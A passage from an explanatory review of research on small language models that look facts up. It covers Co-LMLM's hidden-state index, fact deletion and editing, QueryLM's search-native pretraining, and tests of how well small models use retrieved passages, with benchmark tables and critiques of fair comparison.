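As before, the training penalty leaves out the inserted answer and the closing marker but counts the opening marker, because the model has to learn when to search. This penalty alone would not make the hidden state a good query, so Feldman and colleagues add a contrastive loss, which pulls matching items together and pushes others apart.

Take a training batch that contains B facts. For fact i, the model produces fᵢ, its hidden state at the marker in the document, and qᵢ, its hidden state at a similar marker placed after the generated question. The program scales both lists to length 1, so that their product fᵢ·qᵢ is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. It then calculates

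ℓᵢ(f→q) = log [ exp(fᵢ·qᵢ / τ) ÷ Σₖ exp(fᵢ·qₖ / τ) ],

where k runs over all B questions. The fraction works like a multiple-choice test. It is the probability of picking the right question for this point in the document from all the questions in the batch. The constant τ, set to 0.07, makes small differences in similarity count for a lot. If the right question has a similarity of 0.8 and a wrong one has 0.3, the right one gets exp(0.5 / 0.07), or about 1,265 times as much weight. Against 1,000 such wrong questions, it would still have a probability of only 56%, so training would keep pushing them apart.

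The same calculation in the other direction, ℓᵢ(q→f), picks the right document position for each question. The two combine as

L_contrastive = −(1 / 2B) Σᵢ [ ℓᵢ(f→q) + ℓᵢ(q→f) ],

and the complete training objective is

L = L_next-token + 0.25 × L_contrastive.

The questions are used only during training. They help because many pages give Napoleon's birth date in different words, and nearly the same question fits all of them. Training moves the hidden state on each page towards the vector for that question, so the hidden states also move towards one another.

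To build the index, the team runs the finished model over the annotated corpus. At each marker, they save the hidden state as a key and the original words as the value. They compress the keys so the index fits in memory. Wikipedia yields about 240 million entries, and adding the team's sample of FineWeb-Edu pages brings the total to 2.2 billion. Adding a new document requires only the span tagger and one pass through the model.

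Only the model that produced the keys can use them properly. If a developer fine-tunes the model to follow instructions, its hidden states will shift and the index may no longer match, a problem that Feldman and colleagues leave open. Zhao's database is plain text, so it would still work with a different model, and its queries are readable. When a Co-LMLM answer is wrong, an auditor can read what the index returned but not the query.

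### What Co-LMLM scores, and how it fails

Feldman and colleagues trained models with 135 and 360 million parameters. The table gives results for the 360-million-parameter model trained on 90 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, using the Wikipedia index. SimpleQA is a set of deliberately difficult factual questions, each with a single short answer. In the rows marked "with passages", a BM25 search supplied four passages from Wikipedia. The two SmolLM2 models are the published versions, trained on trillions of tokens.

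| Model | TriviaQA | PopQA, rarest subjects | SimpleQA | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched baseline | 18.6 | 18.9 | 1.3 | 50.5 |
| Co-LMLM | 36.9 | 50.6 | 21.7 | 54.5 |
| Co-LMLM, index off | 9.2 | 17.3 | 0.5 | 33.3 |
| Co-LMLM, forced to look up first | 43.3 | 53.3 | 27.6 | 59.3 |
| Matched baseline, with passages | 42.5 | 33.9 | 15.3 | 86.4 |
| Co-LMLM, with passages | 48.8 | 51.8 | 27.8 | 86.5 |
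| SmolLM2, 360 million, with passages | 52.2 | 36.9 | 17.9 | 86.7 |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion, no lookup | 45.1 | 24.0 | 2.1 | 57.2 |

Almost all of the SimpleQA score comes from the index, since the model scores 0.5 without it. On the five language tasks, Co-LMLM averaged 55.1 and its baseline 55.0. This is stronger evidence of parity than the earlier result, because both models scored far above chance this time. Again, though, moving facts out of the weights did not improve the language scores. Among models trained only on Wikipedia, the 360-million-parameter Co-LMLM scored slightly below its baseline, 40.6 against 41.8.

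Hidden-state queries also outperformed written questions in a controlled test. A variant trained on the same annotated corpus writes out a question before each fact and searches with it. It scored 7.5 on SimpleQA and 15.4 on TriviaQA, well under half of Co-LMLM's scores.

The models are still weak at deciding when to search. When the program forced a lookup before the model began its answer, scores rose in nearly every case, by up to 9.3 points (on T-REx, for the 135-million-parameter model). But on PopQA, forcing a lookup corrected 101 answers and made 63 correct answers wrong, so a builder can't simply force a lookup for every question.

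Feldman and colleagues also read 100 of the PopQA answers. The model got 55 right. Of the 45 errors, 32 came from a search that returned the wrong result, 12 from never searching for the answer, and one from misusing a correct result. One of the 12 questions asked who wrote the screenplay of *Mary's Ankle*. The model looked up the film's year, genre and director but not its screenwriter. Forcing a lookup produced the right name, Luther Reed.

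Some of the searches counted as wrong returned reasonable results. When asked who wrote *Rage*, the model retrieved Bob Woodward, who did write a book of that name, but the test's answer was Jonathan Kellerman. Others were plainly wrong. For example, for a question about the director of the film *The Photo*, the model retrieved a cinematographer and a photographic magazine.

This pattern is fairly encouraging for a system that looks facts up. The model almost never ignores or garbles what the index gives it, at least when that is a phrase of a few words, and developers can improve a search without retraining a model from scratch. The team has released the model, so anyone can check this. Users download a matching index to run with it, according to the release page, lil-lab's *CoLMLM-360M-FW*.

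### Deleting and editing facts

If a fact exists only in a database, deleting its entry should make the system forget it. Zhao and colleagues checked this with TOFU, a test with 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors. The aim is to forget 5% of the authors and keep everything else, so that the model becomes indistinguishable from one that never trained on those authors. A statistical test compares the two models, and a p-value above 0.05 means it finds no clear difference.

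For this test, the team fine-tuned an existing 1-billion-parameter Llama model to use lookups. After they deleted the entries, the model passed with a p-value of 0.31. NPO, a strong method that retrains the model to forget, also passed with 0.14, but its general usefulness score was 0.45, compared with 0.55 for the lookup model and 0.60 for the ideal. Feldman and colleagues report the same pattern for Co-LMLM, with no loss of usefulness when they delete entries.

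Editing facts works the same way. On questions that require several facts in a row, some of them altered, the 382-million-parameter lookup model answered 69.6% according to the altered facts. The best rival method, built on a 7-billion-parameter model, reached 61.8%. The lookup model's score is an upper limit because the model could search the test's own complete database.

TOFU is also an easy case. No other page mentions its fictional authors, and the team made sure that the database held every fact about them. A real person's details may appear in sentences that the annotator missed, and those details stay in the weights. The database may also hold the details in hundreds of differently worded entries that someone has to find. A company that must delete personal data would still be far better off with a database than with an ordinary model, but it couldn't guarantee that it had deleted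 everything.

### Choosing fair rivals

Feldman and colleagues report that their small model scored 21.7 on SimpleQA, in line with GPT-4o-mini and above Claude Sonnet 4.5. The comparison is accurate but not very informative, because those two models answered from memory while the small one had an index of 240 million facts. Claude with a search engine would get a very different result.

The more useful comparison is with an ordinary small model that has a search program. Co-LMLM on its own scores higher than the baseline given retrieved passages on PopQA and SimpleQA, but lower on TriviaQA and T-REx. Plain word search raises the baseline's SimpleQA score from 1.3 to 15.3, so most of the gain there comes from looking things up at all. The search was also crude, since it supplied only four 100-word passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia to a model that had not been trained to read them. Co-LMLM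 still has a large lead on the rarest subjects, scoring 50.6 to the baseline's 33.9.

Adding passages to Co-LMLM raised all four of its scores, and Feldman and colleagues recommend combining passages with Co-LMLM. On TriviaQA, however, the published SmolLM2 of the same size scored 52.2 with passages, while Co-LMLM scored 48.8 with both passages and its index. SmolLM2 had trained on about 40 times as much text, which may matter more here than where the facts are stored.

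Neither paper reports a control model that trains on the same inserted lookups with the replies left in the penalty, so that it learns to search and also memorises what it can. If that model did as well as the masked one, masking would be useful for deleting and editing facts but not for accuracy. Without this control, the results can't separate the benefit of learning to search from the benefit of not remembering. The scores with the index off show what a builder gives up when a search fails.

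The tests also favor the index, because PopQA, T-REx and FActScore all cover the sort of fact that Wikipedia records, and the index comes from Wikipedia. With only this index, the model did poorly at predicting ordinary web pages. With an index of 2.2 billion entries that included web text, it did better than the published SmolLM2 of the same size. A company would need to add its own documents to the index before the model could answer questions about them.

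The two Cornell papers also report different PopQA scores for the entity–relation system. Zhao and colleagues reported 50.8, but when Feldman and colleagues rebuilt the system with better annotations and a matching architecture, it scored 26.6. The scores probably differ because Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4 reword each question as a sentence to complete, which suits a model that has never learned to answer questions. When both the rebuilt system and Co-LMLM were trained only on Wikipedia, Co-LMLM scored far higher on most tests, but they tied on T-REx at 47.4.

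The largest gap in the evidence is model size, since nobody has pretrained either kind with as many as 1 billion parameters. In the last row of the table, an ordinary SmolLM2 with 1.7 billion parameters and no lookup beats the 360-million-parameter Co-LMLM on TriviaQA, which asks about fairly well-known things, but scores only 2.1 on SimpleQA. So in a larger model, lookups would probably add less on common facts but still add a great deal on rare ones. Ponkshe and colleagues have trained models of up to 3.3 billion parameters by a related method, in which the model writes free-text queries to a search program.

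## Putting web searches into the training text

Ponkshe and colleagues call their method Search-Native Pretraining and the resulting models QueryLM. They insert web searches into ordinary documents at points where a search would help predict the next words, then train a model on this text from the first step of pretraining. They don't build a database of facts. QueryLM writes its queries in plain words, so an operator can connect it to a different search program without retraining it, and an auditor can read what it searched for.

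### Marking up the corpus

Zhao and colleagues put a lookup just before the fact, for example between "Dante Alighieri was born in" and "May 1265". Ponkshe and colleagues allow searches in more places. One can come right after "Dante Alighieri", before the sentence calls for any particular fact. Another can come between "originally titled his masterwork" and "La Commedia", where the query's writer has to check the earlier text to see whose masterwork it is.

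The team prepared the corpus in six steps:

1. They had GLM-5.2, a large language model, read 10,000 Wikipedia articles in full and mark where a search could help to predict a name, date or quantity. GLM-5.2 then wrote a query for each place, seeing only the 1,600 characters before it.
2. A BM25 program ran these queries against FineWeb-Edu. The team discarded any passage that shared at least 35% of its three-word sequences with the article, because a copy of the article would give the answer away.
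3. They fine-tuned Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, on the marked-up articles, which contained about 20 searches each. This model is the annotator.
4. The annotator read every document in the training corpus once. After each token, it calculated the probability that a search comes next. The team kept positions that scored at least 5%, spaced at least 40 characters apart, and the annotator wrote a query of up to 24 tokens for each from the preceding text alone.
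5. A BM25 program ran the queries against Sphere, the index of 134 million web documents, and cut the results down to the sentences that best matched each query.
6. A final program compared each result with the next 260 characters of the document and deleted the search if they had too few words in common.

The 5% threshold is stricter than it sounds. The example articles were 2,000 to 9,000 characters long, so a search followed only about 1% to 4% of tokens.

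In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) scored every position in a text for a possible tool call. They had a 6.7-billion-parameter model insert calls to a search program, a calculator and other tools into web text. They kept a call only if the model predicted the following words better with the call and its result than with no call or with a call that returned nothing. They then fine-tuned the same model on the resulting text.

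This filter measures directly whether a search was useful, but someone has to run a model several times for each candidate. Ponkshe and colleagues used a much cheaper and cruder measure:

overlap = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the result + words in the continuation).

Searches that scored at least 0.1 were kept. A 70-word result and a 45-word continuation need to share only six words to pass, and words such as "the" and "in" normally count toward the six.

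This measure also favours web pages that repeat the document's own sentences. The team removed near-copies when they made the 10,000 examples, but they do not describe doing so for the full corpus. If many copies remained, the model learned that search results often contain the next sentence word for word, which is rarely true of a live search.

*The Web Is Your Oyster* (2021), by researchers at Facebook and several universities, proposed Sphere, a snapshot of the web, as a replacement for Wikipedia as a source for factual tasks. Meta AI split it into 906 million passages of 100 tokens. The text is uneven, and embedding search outperformed BM25 on Wikipedia but not on Sphere. Ponkshe and colleagues chose Sphere over a 100-billion-token part of FineWeb-Edu because search results from Sphere did more to raise the probability of the words that came next in the document.

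### What a search does to the training penalty

With an invented query and result, the Dante sentence looks like this after annotation:

Dante Alighieri was born in [search: Dante Alighieri date of birth → The poet Dante Alighieri was born in Florence in May 1265 …] May 1265.

QueryLM's training uses the same loss masking as Zhao and colleagues' method, so the loss counts the document's words and the query but not the result. Their database returns the exact value, whereas QueryLM has to find "May 1265" among several sentences that sometimes don't include it.

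When a search result contains the answer, as with Napoleon's birth date, training pushes the model much less to memorise it. If the search returned only a page about Florence, the penalty stays high and training still pushes the model to memorise the date. The same happens if the overlap filter deleted the search, because the program leaves the sentence in the training text. The method therefore encourages the model to memorise what the search program fails to find. This is reasonable, though many of those facts will be too rare for a small model to learn.

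Masking also helps in reinforcement learning. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) taught models to search by rewarding them when their final answer matched the right one. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.1% on seven question sets with the retrieved text masked and 34.3% without masking.

### The models, and who gets to search

Ponkshe and colleagues trained a 360-million-parameter model on Wikipedia, mainly to compare it with Zhao and colleagues' lookup models. They trained three larger models, with 400 million, 1.4 billion and 3.3 billion parameters, on DCLM-Edu, a more varied collection of web pages selected for educational value. They trained these three with Karpathy's program nanochat, which adds a table of extra parameters to every second layer, with one row for each word in the vocabulary. The sizes given here exclude those tables. The tables bring the 1.4-billion-parameter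 model to 2.6 billion parameters and the 3.3-billion-parameter model to 5.5 billion.

Each QueryLM has a matched baseline with the same architecture and about the same number of arithmetic operations in pretraining. Search results take computation even though they are excluded from the penalty, so the baselines were trained on more document text. At 3.3 billion parameters, QueryLM was trained on 64 billion tokens of documents and the baseline on 99.8 billion, of which about 35 billion were repeats.

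The team then fine-tuned copies of each model in two ways. Standard fine-tuning follows a published recipe for chat models that includes some searching. Search-heavy fine-tuning uses about 53,000 conversations, and the team ran about a fifth of them through the annotator to add searches. The search-heavy version tests whether a developer could skip the special pretraining and teach search afterwards.

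The main test averages scores on eight question sets. Questions in TriviaQA, Natural Questions, PopQA and WebQuestions are about single facts. Those in HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle require facts from more than one document. All but WebQuestions also appear in the tests by Jin and colleagues. Before fine-tuning, the models get four worked examples, and a program checks whether the right answer appears in the next 24 tokens. After fine-tuning, they get no examples and a larger model grades the answers, so scores from the two stages aren't comparable.

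Some of the comparisons give search to only one side.

| Comparison | How QueryLM searches | How the other model searches |
|---|---|---|
| Matched baselines, before fine-tuning | Its own queries | Receives QueryLM's queries and results |
| Matched baselines, after fine-tuning | Its own queries | Its own queries |
| Published SmolLM and Qwen models | Its own queries | No search |
| Lookup models, including Co-LMLM | Its own queries | Their own databases |
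| FreshQA (questions about current facts), before fine-tuning | Its own queries | No search |
| FreshQA, after search-heavy fine-tuning | Its own queries | Its own queries |

The most striking claim comes from one of the unequal comparisons. QueryLM, with 400 million parameters, averaged 24.8% when it searched with Tavily, a commercial web search service. The published SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters and used about 6,700 times as much pretraining computation, averaged 23.6% answering from memory. QueryLM's lead comes entirely from PopQA, where it scored 37.3% and SmolLM3 scored 20.3%. On the other seven sets, SmolLM3 averaged 24.0% and QueryLM 23.0%.

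Jin and colleagues' results suggest how much search would have helped a model like SmolLM3. An ordinary Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters averaged 13.4% on their seven sets without search and 27.0% with three retrieved passages in its prompt. Jin and colleagues counted only exact matches, so their scores aren't comparable with Ponkshe and colleagues', but doubling SmolLM3's score would put it far ahead of the small QueryLM.

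### A 1.4-billion-parameter model against one more than twice its size

The comparison with the matched baselines is more informative, since both QueryLM and the baselines get search. Ponkshe and colleagues say the 1.4-billion-parameter QueryLM matches or beats the 3.3-billion-parameter baseline on knowledge-intensive tasks. QueryLM used about a fifth as much pretraining computation. The table gives percentages, with Tavily as the search program.

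| Question set | QueryLM 1.4B, before fine-tuning | Baseline 3.3B, before fine-tuning | QueryLM 1.4B, after search-heavy fine-tuning | Baseline 3.3B, after search-heavy fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.7 | 58.1 | 70.0 | 70.2 |
| Natural Questions | 33.7 | 24.1 | 41.9 | 40.5 |
| PopQA | 39.1 | 33.3 | 40.7 | 39.3 |
| WebQuestions | 34.2 | 22.3 | 50.7 | 52.0 |
| HotpotQA | 24.1 | 19.8 | 31.3 | 32.1 |
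| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 22.2 | 20.9 | 28.1 | 24.4 |
| MuSiQue | 6.7 | 5.7 | 11.9 | 12.6 |
| Bamboogle | 9.9 | 7.4 | 13.2 | 24.0 |
| Average | 30.3 | 23.9 | 36.0 | 36.9 |

The smaller model leads on all eight sets before fine-tuning, but that comparison puts the baseline at a disadvantage. The baseline has never seen a search marker, and it sees search results only in the four examples in its prompt. With a local Wikipedia index, the 1.4-billion-parameter baseline averaged 11.9 with search results and 15.2 without them, so the results lowered its average. The comparison also doesn't reflect real use, because users would only get a model after fine-tuning.

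After search-heavy fine-tuning, the smaller model's average score is about equal to that of a model 2.4 times its size. Bamboogle is the exception, but its margins of error are six to seven points either way. Matching the larger model is still a good outcome for a builder who is short of memory.

For a fair test against Co-LMLM, the team trained a 400-million-parameter QueryLM for ten times as long and had it search the same sources with BM25. QueryLM averaged 19.8, close to Co-LMLM's 19.1. Co-LMLM did better on PopQA (30.4 versus 18.3), while QueryLM did better on HotpotQA (18.2 versus 8.4). An index of short facts suits questions about one obscure entity, and free-text search seems to suit questions that need several documents.

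The choice of search program mattered more than any of this. Switching the 400-million-parameter QueryLM from BM25 to Tavily raised its average from 19.8 to 27.7.

### What remains after fine-tuning

Annotating a pretraining corpus is necessary only if fine-tuning can't teach a baseline to search as well as QueryLM does. The table gives averages over the eight sets, with the baseline first.

| Size | Before fine-tuning | After standard fine-tuning | After search-heavy fine-tuning |
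|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 7.5 → 24.8 | 16.5 → 22.2 | 22.4 → 26.2 |
| 1.4 billion | 18.6 → 30.3 | 20.4 → 27.8 | 33.1 → 36.0 |
| 3.3 billion | 23.9 → 32.0 | 27.5 → 33.7 | 36.9 → 39.4 |

QueryLM stays ahead in every row, by 2.5 to 3.8 points after search-heavy fine-tuning. But that fine-tuning was very short, with only 33 weight updates for the models trained on web pages, after as many as 95,172 in pretraining. The baselines improved a great deal in that time, and Ponkshe and colleagues did not report results for longer fine-tuning.

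A DatologyAI team tested fine-tuning under more favourable conditions in *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026). They took 300 million tokens each of symbolic music, chemistry and mathematical proofs, and trained 1-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens of general text. In some runs, they mixed the specialist data into pretraining, repeating it as often as necessary. They then fine-tuned every model on the specialist data until its error on unseen examples stopped falling. The models that had seen this data in pretraining had 0.8% to 2.0% less error than the others and scored up to 6 points higher on a maths test.

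Their explanation is that a model trained only on a small dataset soon starts to memorise the examples, whereas in pretraining the general text mixed in with them prevents this. That gives some reason to expect QueryLM's lead to last through longer fine-tuning. However, their data taught subject knowledge, and the habit of searching may be easier to learn late in training.

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to search after pretraining. Jin and colleagues used it to raise their 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score from 27.0 with plain retrieval to 32.5. Ponkshe and colleagues did not apply reinforcement learning to QueryLM or its baselines, so a builder with a good ordinary model should probably try reinforcement learning before paying for a new pretraining run.

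### Writing queries and reading results

QueryLM's lead could come from better queries or from better reading. To separate the two, the team took the models after search-heavy fine-tuning and replaced their queries with ones written by Qwen3-30B, a much larger model. The new queries helped the baselines more than they helped QueryLM, so QueryLM's own queries were already better than theirs.

When each QueryLM and its baseline were given the same queries, the QueryLMs with 400 million and 1.4 billion parameters still scored higher, so they were also better at using the search results. At 3.3 billion parameters, the baseline scored higher. Ponkshe and colleagues suggest that this is because larger models know more and reason better about what is in the prompt. The baseline had also trained on 56% more document text, some of it twice, and this extra training might matter more for larger models.

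Other results at this size are equally close. When each model made one search per question and a program checked whether the model's output contained the right answer, the 3.3-billion-parameter QueryLM averaged 36.9 and its baseline 36.8. The 2.5-point lead in the table was measured with a larger model judging the answers and a second search allowed for questions about several documents.

QueryLM's gain from a second search does show that it learned something. On the sets that need several documents, with BM25 over Sphere, an optional second search raised the fine-tuned 3.3-billion-parameter QueryLM's score from 20.2 to 21.7. The baseline rose only from 21.5 to 21.7, so the second search brought QueryLM level with the baseline but not above it.

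None of these tests shows whether the model can tell when it needs to search, because the program always forces the first search. Schick and colleagues also had to make their model call tools more often, by starting a call whenever the marker for one was among the ten most likely next tokens. Forcing a lookup raised most of Co-LMLM's scores. Deciding when to search is one of the main skills a small model without facts is supposed to have, but there is still little evidence that such models can do it.

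### Weaker memory, and no gain in reasoning

Without search, QueryLM does worse than its baseline, as its designers intended. Before fine-tuning, the difference is small. The 3.3-billion-parameter model averaged 14.6 closed-book, about 87% of its baseline's 16.7, after reading 36% less document text. Masking evidently left most of the memorised facts in place. Cohen and colleagues' placeholder models lose far more.

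After search-heavy fine-tuning, the closed-book average of the 3.3-billion-parameter QueryLM fell to 5.0, while the baseline scored 15.4. The 1.4-billion-parameter QueryLM scored 8.1 and its baseline 17.7. Fine-tuning for 33 updates is unlikely to have erased that many facts. The fine-tuning conversations put each search at the start of a sentence to teach the model to search before it makes a claim, so it may answer badly when it can't search. Whatever the cause, someone using the model offline would get worse answers than from the baseline.

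Ponkshe and colleagues also ran eight closed-book tests of language and everyday reasoning, including HellaSwag and ARC.

| Size | Stage | Baseline | QueryLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | Before fine-tuning | 43.8 | 41.9 |
| 1.4 billion | Before fine-tuning | 51.4 | 50.3 |
| 3.3 billion | Before fine-tuning | 56.0 | 53.5 |
| 3.3 billion | After standard fine-tuning | 56.4 | 54.2 |
| 3.3 billion | After search-heavy fine-tuning | 53.8 | 53.1 |

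The paper describes the models as comparable after fine-tuning, but at 3.3 billion parameters only the search-heavy version is comparable to the baseline, partly because the baseline got worse. On the easier half of ARC, the baseline's score fell from 73.8 to 58.6, while QueryLM's fell from 70.2 to 64.6.

The deficit probably comes from reading less text. A 3.3-billion-parameter variant trained with only two searches per document scored 55.9 before fine-tuning, almost the same as the baseline. These results don't support the idea that a model will reason better if it has fewer facts to store, but they don't refute it either, because the closed-book scores show that QueryLM still stored most of them.

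### Why perfect evidence makes poor training text

The team tested whether it is best to put the most accurate search results available into the training text. They trained 360-million-parameter models on the same Wikipedia documents with the same queries, changing only the results. One variant used a language model's summaries of the retrieved pages. Another, which they call the oracle, used summaries of the training document itself, so the result always contained the fact being searched for.

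They used perplexity to measure how well each model predicted 400 new documents. Perplexity is e raised to the average penalty per token. A perplexity of 8 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity and higher question-answering scores are better.

| Results in the training text | Perplexity, no results | Perplexity, prepared results | Perplexity, live search | Single-fact questions | Several-document questions |
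|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary model) | 7.57 | 10.01 | 9.70 | 3.2 (closed-book) | 0.2 (closed-book) |
| Raw sentences from the search | 7.96 | 7.44 | 7.78 | 12.2 | 5.7 |
| Summaries of the retrieved pages | 7.60 | 7.09 | 7.47 | 8.3 | 0.5 |
| Oracle | 10.17 | 5.03 | 10.07 | 9.7 | 4.0 |

With prepared results, the oracle model has by far the lowest perplexity, 5.03. With live search, its perplexity doubles to 10.07, about the same as with no results. During training, the answer was always in the passage, so the model learned little besides copying from it. A live search over Sphere often returns something only loosely related, which the model's training didn't include. The oracle model also scored lowest on the general tests, at 31.8 compared with 33.7 for the default model and 35.1 for the ordinary one.

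The model trained on summaries did worse on questions than the default model, which was trained on raw sentences, even though the summaries contained real search results in a cleaner form. Its pretraining also took about a quarter less computation, which could explain part of the difference. More importantly, the questions came with raw sentences from a live search, the same format the default model was trained on. A system that summarises its search results before the model sees them might do better with a model trained on summaries.

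*Noise-Robust Abstractive Compression in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2025) gives some independent support. It describes a small model that condenses retrieved documents, trained with or without added noisy documents. The noisy training made almost no difference when every document was useful, but with it, performance fell less when misleading documents were mixed in. So a builder should annotate the corpus with the kind of search program the finished system will use, and leave the search program's mistakes in.

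Even with live search, the default model predicted new documents slightly worse than the ordinary model did without search (7.78 versus 7.57). The ordinary model had been trained on twice as much document text. Search helps much more with answering questions than with predicting the next word of an average page, because most of the page contains nothing to look up.

### Following an edited passage

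To see whether QueryLM relies on its search results or its memory, the team took 1,000 facts from DCLM-Edu documents and had gpt-oss-120b, a large open model, edit the supporting passages so that they stated something plausible but false. One edited passage gave Albert Einstein's birth year as 1889 instead of 1879. The team then calculated

margin = log P(true value) − log P(false value),

which is positive if the model favours the true value. The table shows the margins after search-heavy fine-tuning.

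| Passage in the prompt | Model | 400 million | 1.4 billion | 3.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Baseline | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| None | QueryLM | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| True | Baseline | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| True | QueryLM | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Edited | Baseline | −1.07 | −0.82 | −0.57 |
| Edited | QueryLM | −1.46 | −1.47 | −0.93 |

At 1.4 billion parameters, the edited passage made the false value about 4.3 times as likely as the true one for QueryLM, and about 2.3 times as likely for the baseline. QueryLM's predictions shifted further in both directions, so it gives more weight to the passage's contents. Edited passages have less effect on the largest models, perhaps because those models have more memorized knowledge to counter the text.

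Before fine-tuning, much of this difference disappeared when the passage went at the start of the baseline's prompt instead of in the middle of the sentence. With a true passage, the 3.3-billion-parameter baseline and QueryLM both had a margin of 0.89. With an edited one, the baseline's margin was −0.91 and QueryLM's was −0.75, so the baseline could already use a passage in a familiar place. Ponkshe and colleagues report no such control for the fine-tuned models, so part of QueryLM's advantage after fine-tuning may still come from being more used to results in the middle of a text.

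The team repeated the test on the eight question sets, giving both models the same passages. QueryLM gave the answer supported by the passage more often than the baseline did, especially when the team had edited the passage. HaluEval and RAGTruth pair a supported answer with a made-up one. On both, QueryLM preferred the supported answer more often than the baseline did at every size when it had the relevant text.

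A model that accepts an edited passage so readily will accept a wrong web page too. The FreshQA results hint at a related problem with questions that contain a false assumption. After search-heavy fine-tuning, with both models searching, QueryLM scored lower than the baseline on these questions at all three sizes, for example 2.4% compared with 6.5% at 1.4 billion parameters, although the differences are within the margins of error. Overall, the 3.3-billion-parameter QueryLM got 25.4% right and the baseline 24.2%.

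## Testing whether the model uses the passages it is given

A passage can supply an answer the model didn't have, but it can also lead the model away from an answer it would have given correctly on its own. Forced lookups had both effects on Co-LMLM's PopQA answers. An average score on open-book questions combines the two effects, so a builder has to count them separately to see each one.

### Known and unknown questions

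The test takes four steps:

1. Ask the model every question closed-book. Label a question "known" if the answer is right and "unknown" if it is wrong. The labels belong to one model, so another model gets different ones.
2. Ask every question again with the passages that the search program returns.
3. Ask a third time with oracle retrieval, which supplies a passage chosen because it contains the answer.
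4. For each kind of passage, calculate the gain (the share of unknown questions the model now gets right) and the harm (the share of known questions it now gets wrong).

If k is the share of questions the model knows, then

net change = (1 − k) × gain − k × harm.

For lookup to break even, a model that knows half the answers must gain as much accuracy on the questions it couldn't answer as it loses on those it could. A model that knows a tenth of the answers needs a gain only a ninth as large as the loss. Lookup is therefore less risky for a model that remembers little. A model with no stored facts has no correct answers to lose, and its score depends entirely on how well it searches and reads.

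A question the model answers correctly by luck is labeled as known, and almost any change to the prompt will turn some lucky guesses into wrong answers. A builder should ask the known questions a second time, in different words and still without a passage, to see how many the model now gets wrong.

### Five models and 1,000 questions

Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, ran this test on five chat models with 360 million to 8 billion parameters and no special training in using passages. Half of the 1,000 questions came from Natural Questions and half from HotpotQA. Pandey cut about 2% of English Wikipedia into 500,000 passages of 100 words and searched them with BM25 and with an embedding search. For the oracle condition, Pandey chose one of these passages that contained the words of the correct answer. Such a passage existed for 756 questions, and the main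 results cover only those.

The table gives percentages for four of the models. The retrieved passages came from the embedding search. The test for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model was shorter, with 200 questions and no oracle passages.

| | 360 million | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions known closed-book | 1.3 | 9.0 | 13.6 | 18.5 |
| Unknown questions answered, retrieved passages | 0.0 | 4.6 | 6.2 | 8.0 |
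| Unknown questions answered, oracle passages | 0.0 | 10.0 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| Known answers kept, retrieved passages | 0.0 | 36.0 | 46.4 | 48.8 |
| Known answers kept, oracle passages | 0.0 | 43.0 | 54.4 | 58.4 |

With a passage that contains the answer, the 3-billion-parameter model still gets only 12.8% of its unknown questions right, and it loses almost half of the answers it had before. For the 7-billion-parameter model with retrieved passages, the formula gives

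net change = 0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2 = 6.5 − 9.5 = −3.0 points.

Unknown questions outnumber known ones by more than four to one, but searching lowers accuracy on known questions over six times as much as it raises accuracy on unknown ones, so the overall score falls. With oracle passages, searching raises the score by 4.2 points. The same calculation gives a gain of about 4.9 points for the 3-billion-parameter model, which is small for a perfect search.

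Pandey concludes that models below 7 billion parameters are held back by how well they read passages rather than by search, and that models may need to be larger than that to use even half of their oracle passages. If so, a small model that is supposed to look everything up would not work. Rewording the prompt didn't help. On a 200-question pilot, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 19.5% without passages and between 9.0% and 12.5% with them, even when the prompt allowed it to ignore unhelpful passages.

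In 73% of the 3-billion-parameter model's failures, its answer had no meaningful overlap with the passage. When asked which country the Jutland Peninsula is in, it described the peninsula as a large body of water. In other cases it picked the wrong name. For example, it gave Liam Neeson as the director of *Schindler's List*.

### Why these scores are probably too low

The oracle passages are the study's weakest point. Pandey sampled Wikipedia by article title, so the collection contains the best article for only about one question in fifty. Other articles repeat many of the same facts, but hardly enough to explain why 76% of questions got an oracle passage. Most of these passages probably mention the answer without supporting it. For the question about *Schindler's List*, a passage about another film that Steven Spielberg directed would qualify.

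Some of the counted failures may therefore be correct refusals. The 3-billion-parameter model replied that it couldn't determine from the context who wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera*. That was the right reply if the passage mentioned Andrew Lloyd Webber but not the musical. Refusals like this made up 24% of the 7-billion-parameter model's failures. Pandey acknowledges that some passages may mention the answer only incidentally, and found that dropping the worst-matching 15% changed the scores by at most a point. But if most of the passages are poor, dropping 15% wouldn't reveal the problem.

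Exact-match scoring further understates how well models use passages, because it accepts only the reference answer. A reply that the Eiffel Tower "was constructed between 1887 and 1889" counts as wrong when the reference is "1889". This matters most for the harm figure, because a model that replied "1889" closed-book may start its reply with "According to the context" when given a passage, and the scoring then records a lost answer when only the wording has changed. Counting such replies as correct raises the 7-billion-parameter model's oracle score on unknown questions from 14.6% to about 21%.

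The four models in the table also ran with their weights rounded to 4 bits, which is realistic for a model on a phone. The 8-billion-parameter model ran at 16 bits and also did worse with retrieved passages (16.5% to 17.5%) than without them (24.0%). But without results for oracle passages at 16 bits, we can't tell whether rounding made the models worse at reading.

The small collection also hurt results with retrieved passages. The embedding search put a passage containing the answer in its top five for only about a quarter of the questions. The study's overall figure is 16.3%, but that seems to include a third question set for which the collection contained nothing. When Jin and colleagues gave the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model three passages from all of Wikipedia, its score on Natural Questions rose from 10.6% to 34.8%. Even if the model still answered every question it had got right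 without passages, it must have answered at least 27% of the ones it had missed, more than twice what Pandey measured with oracle passages.

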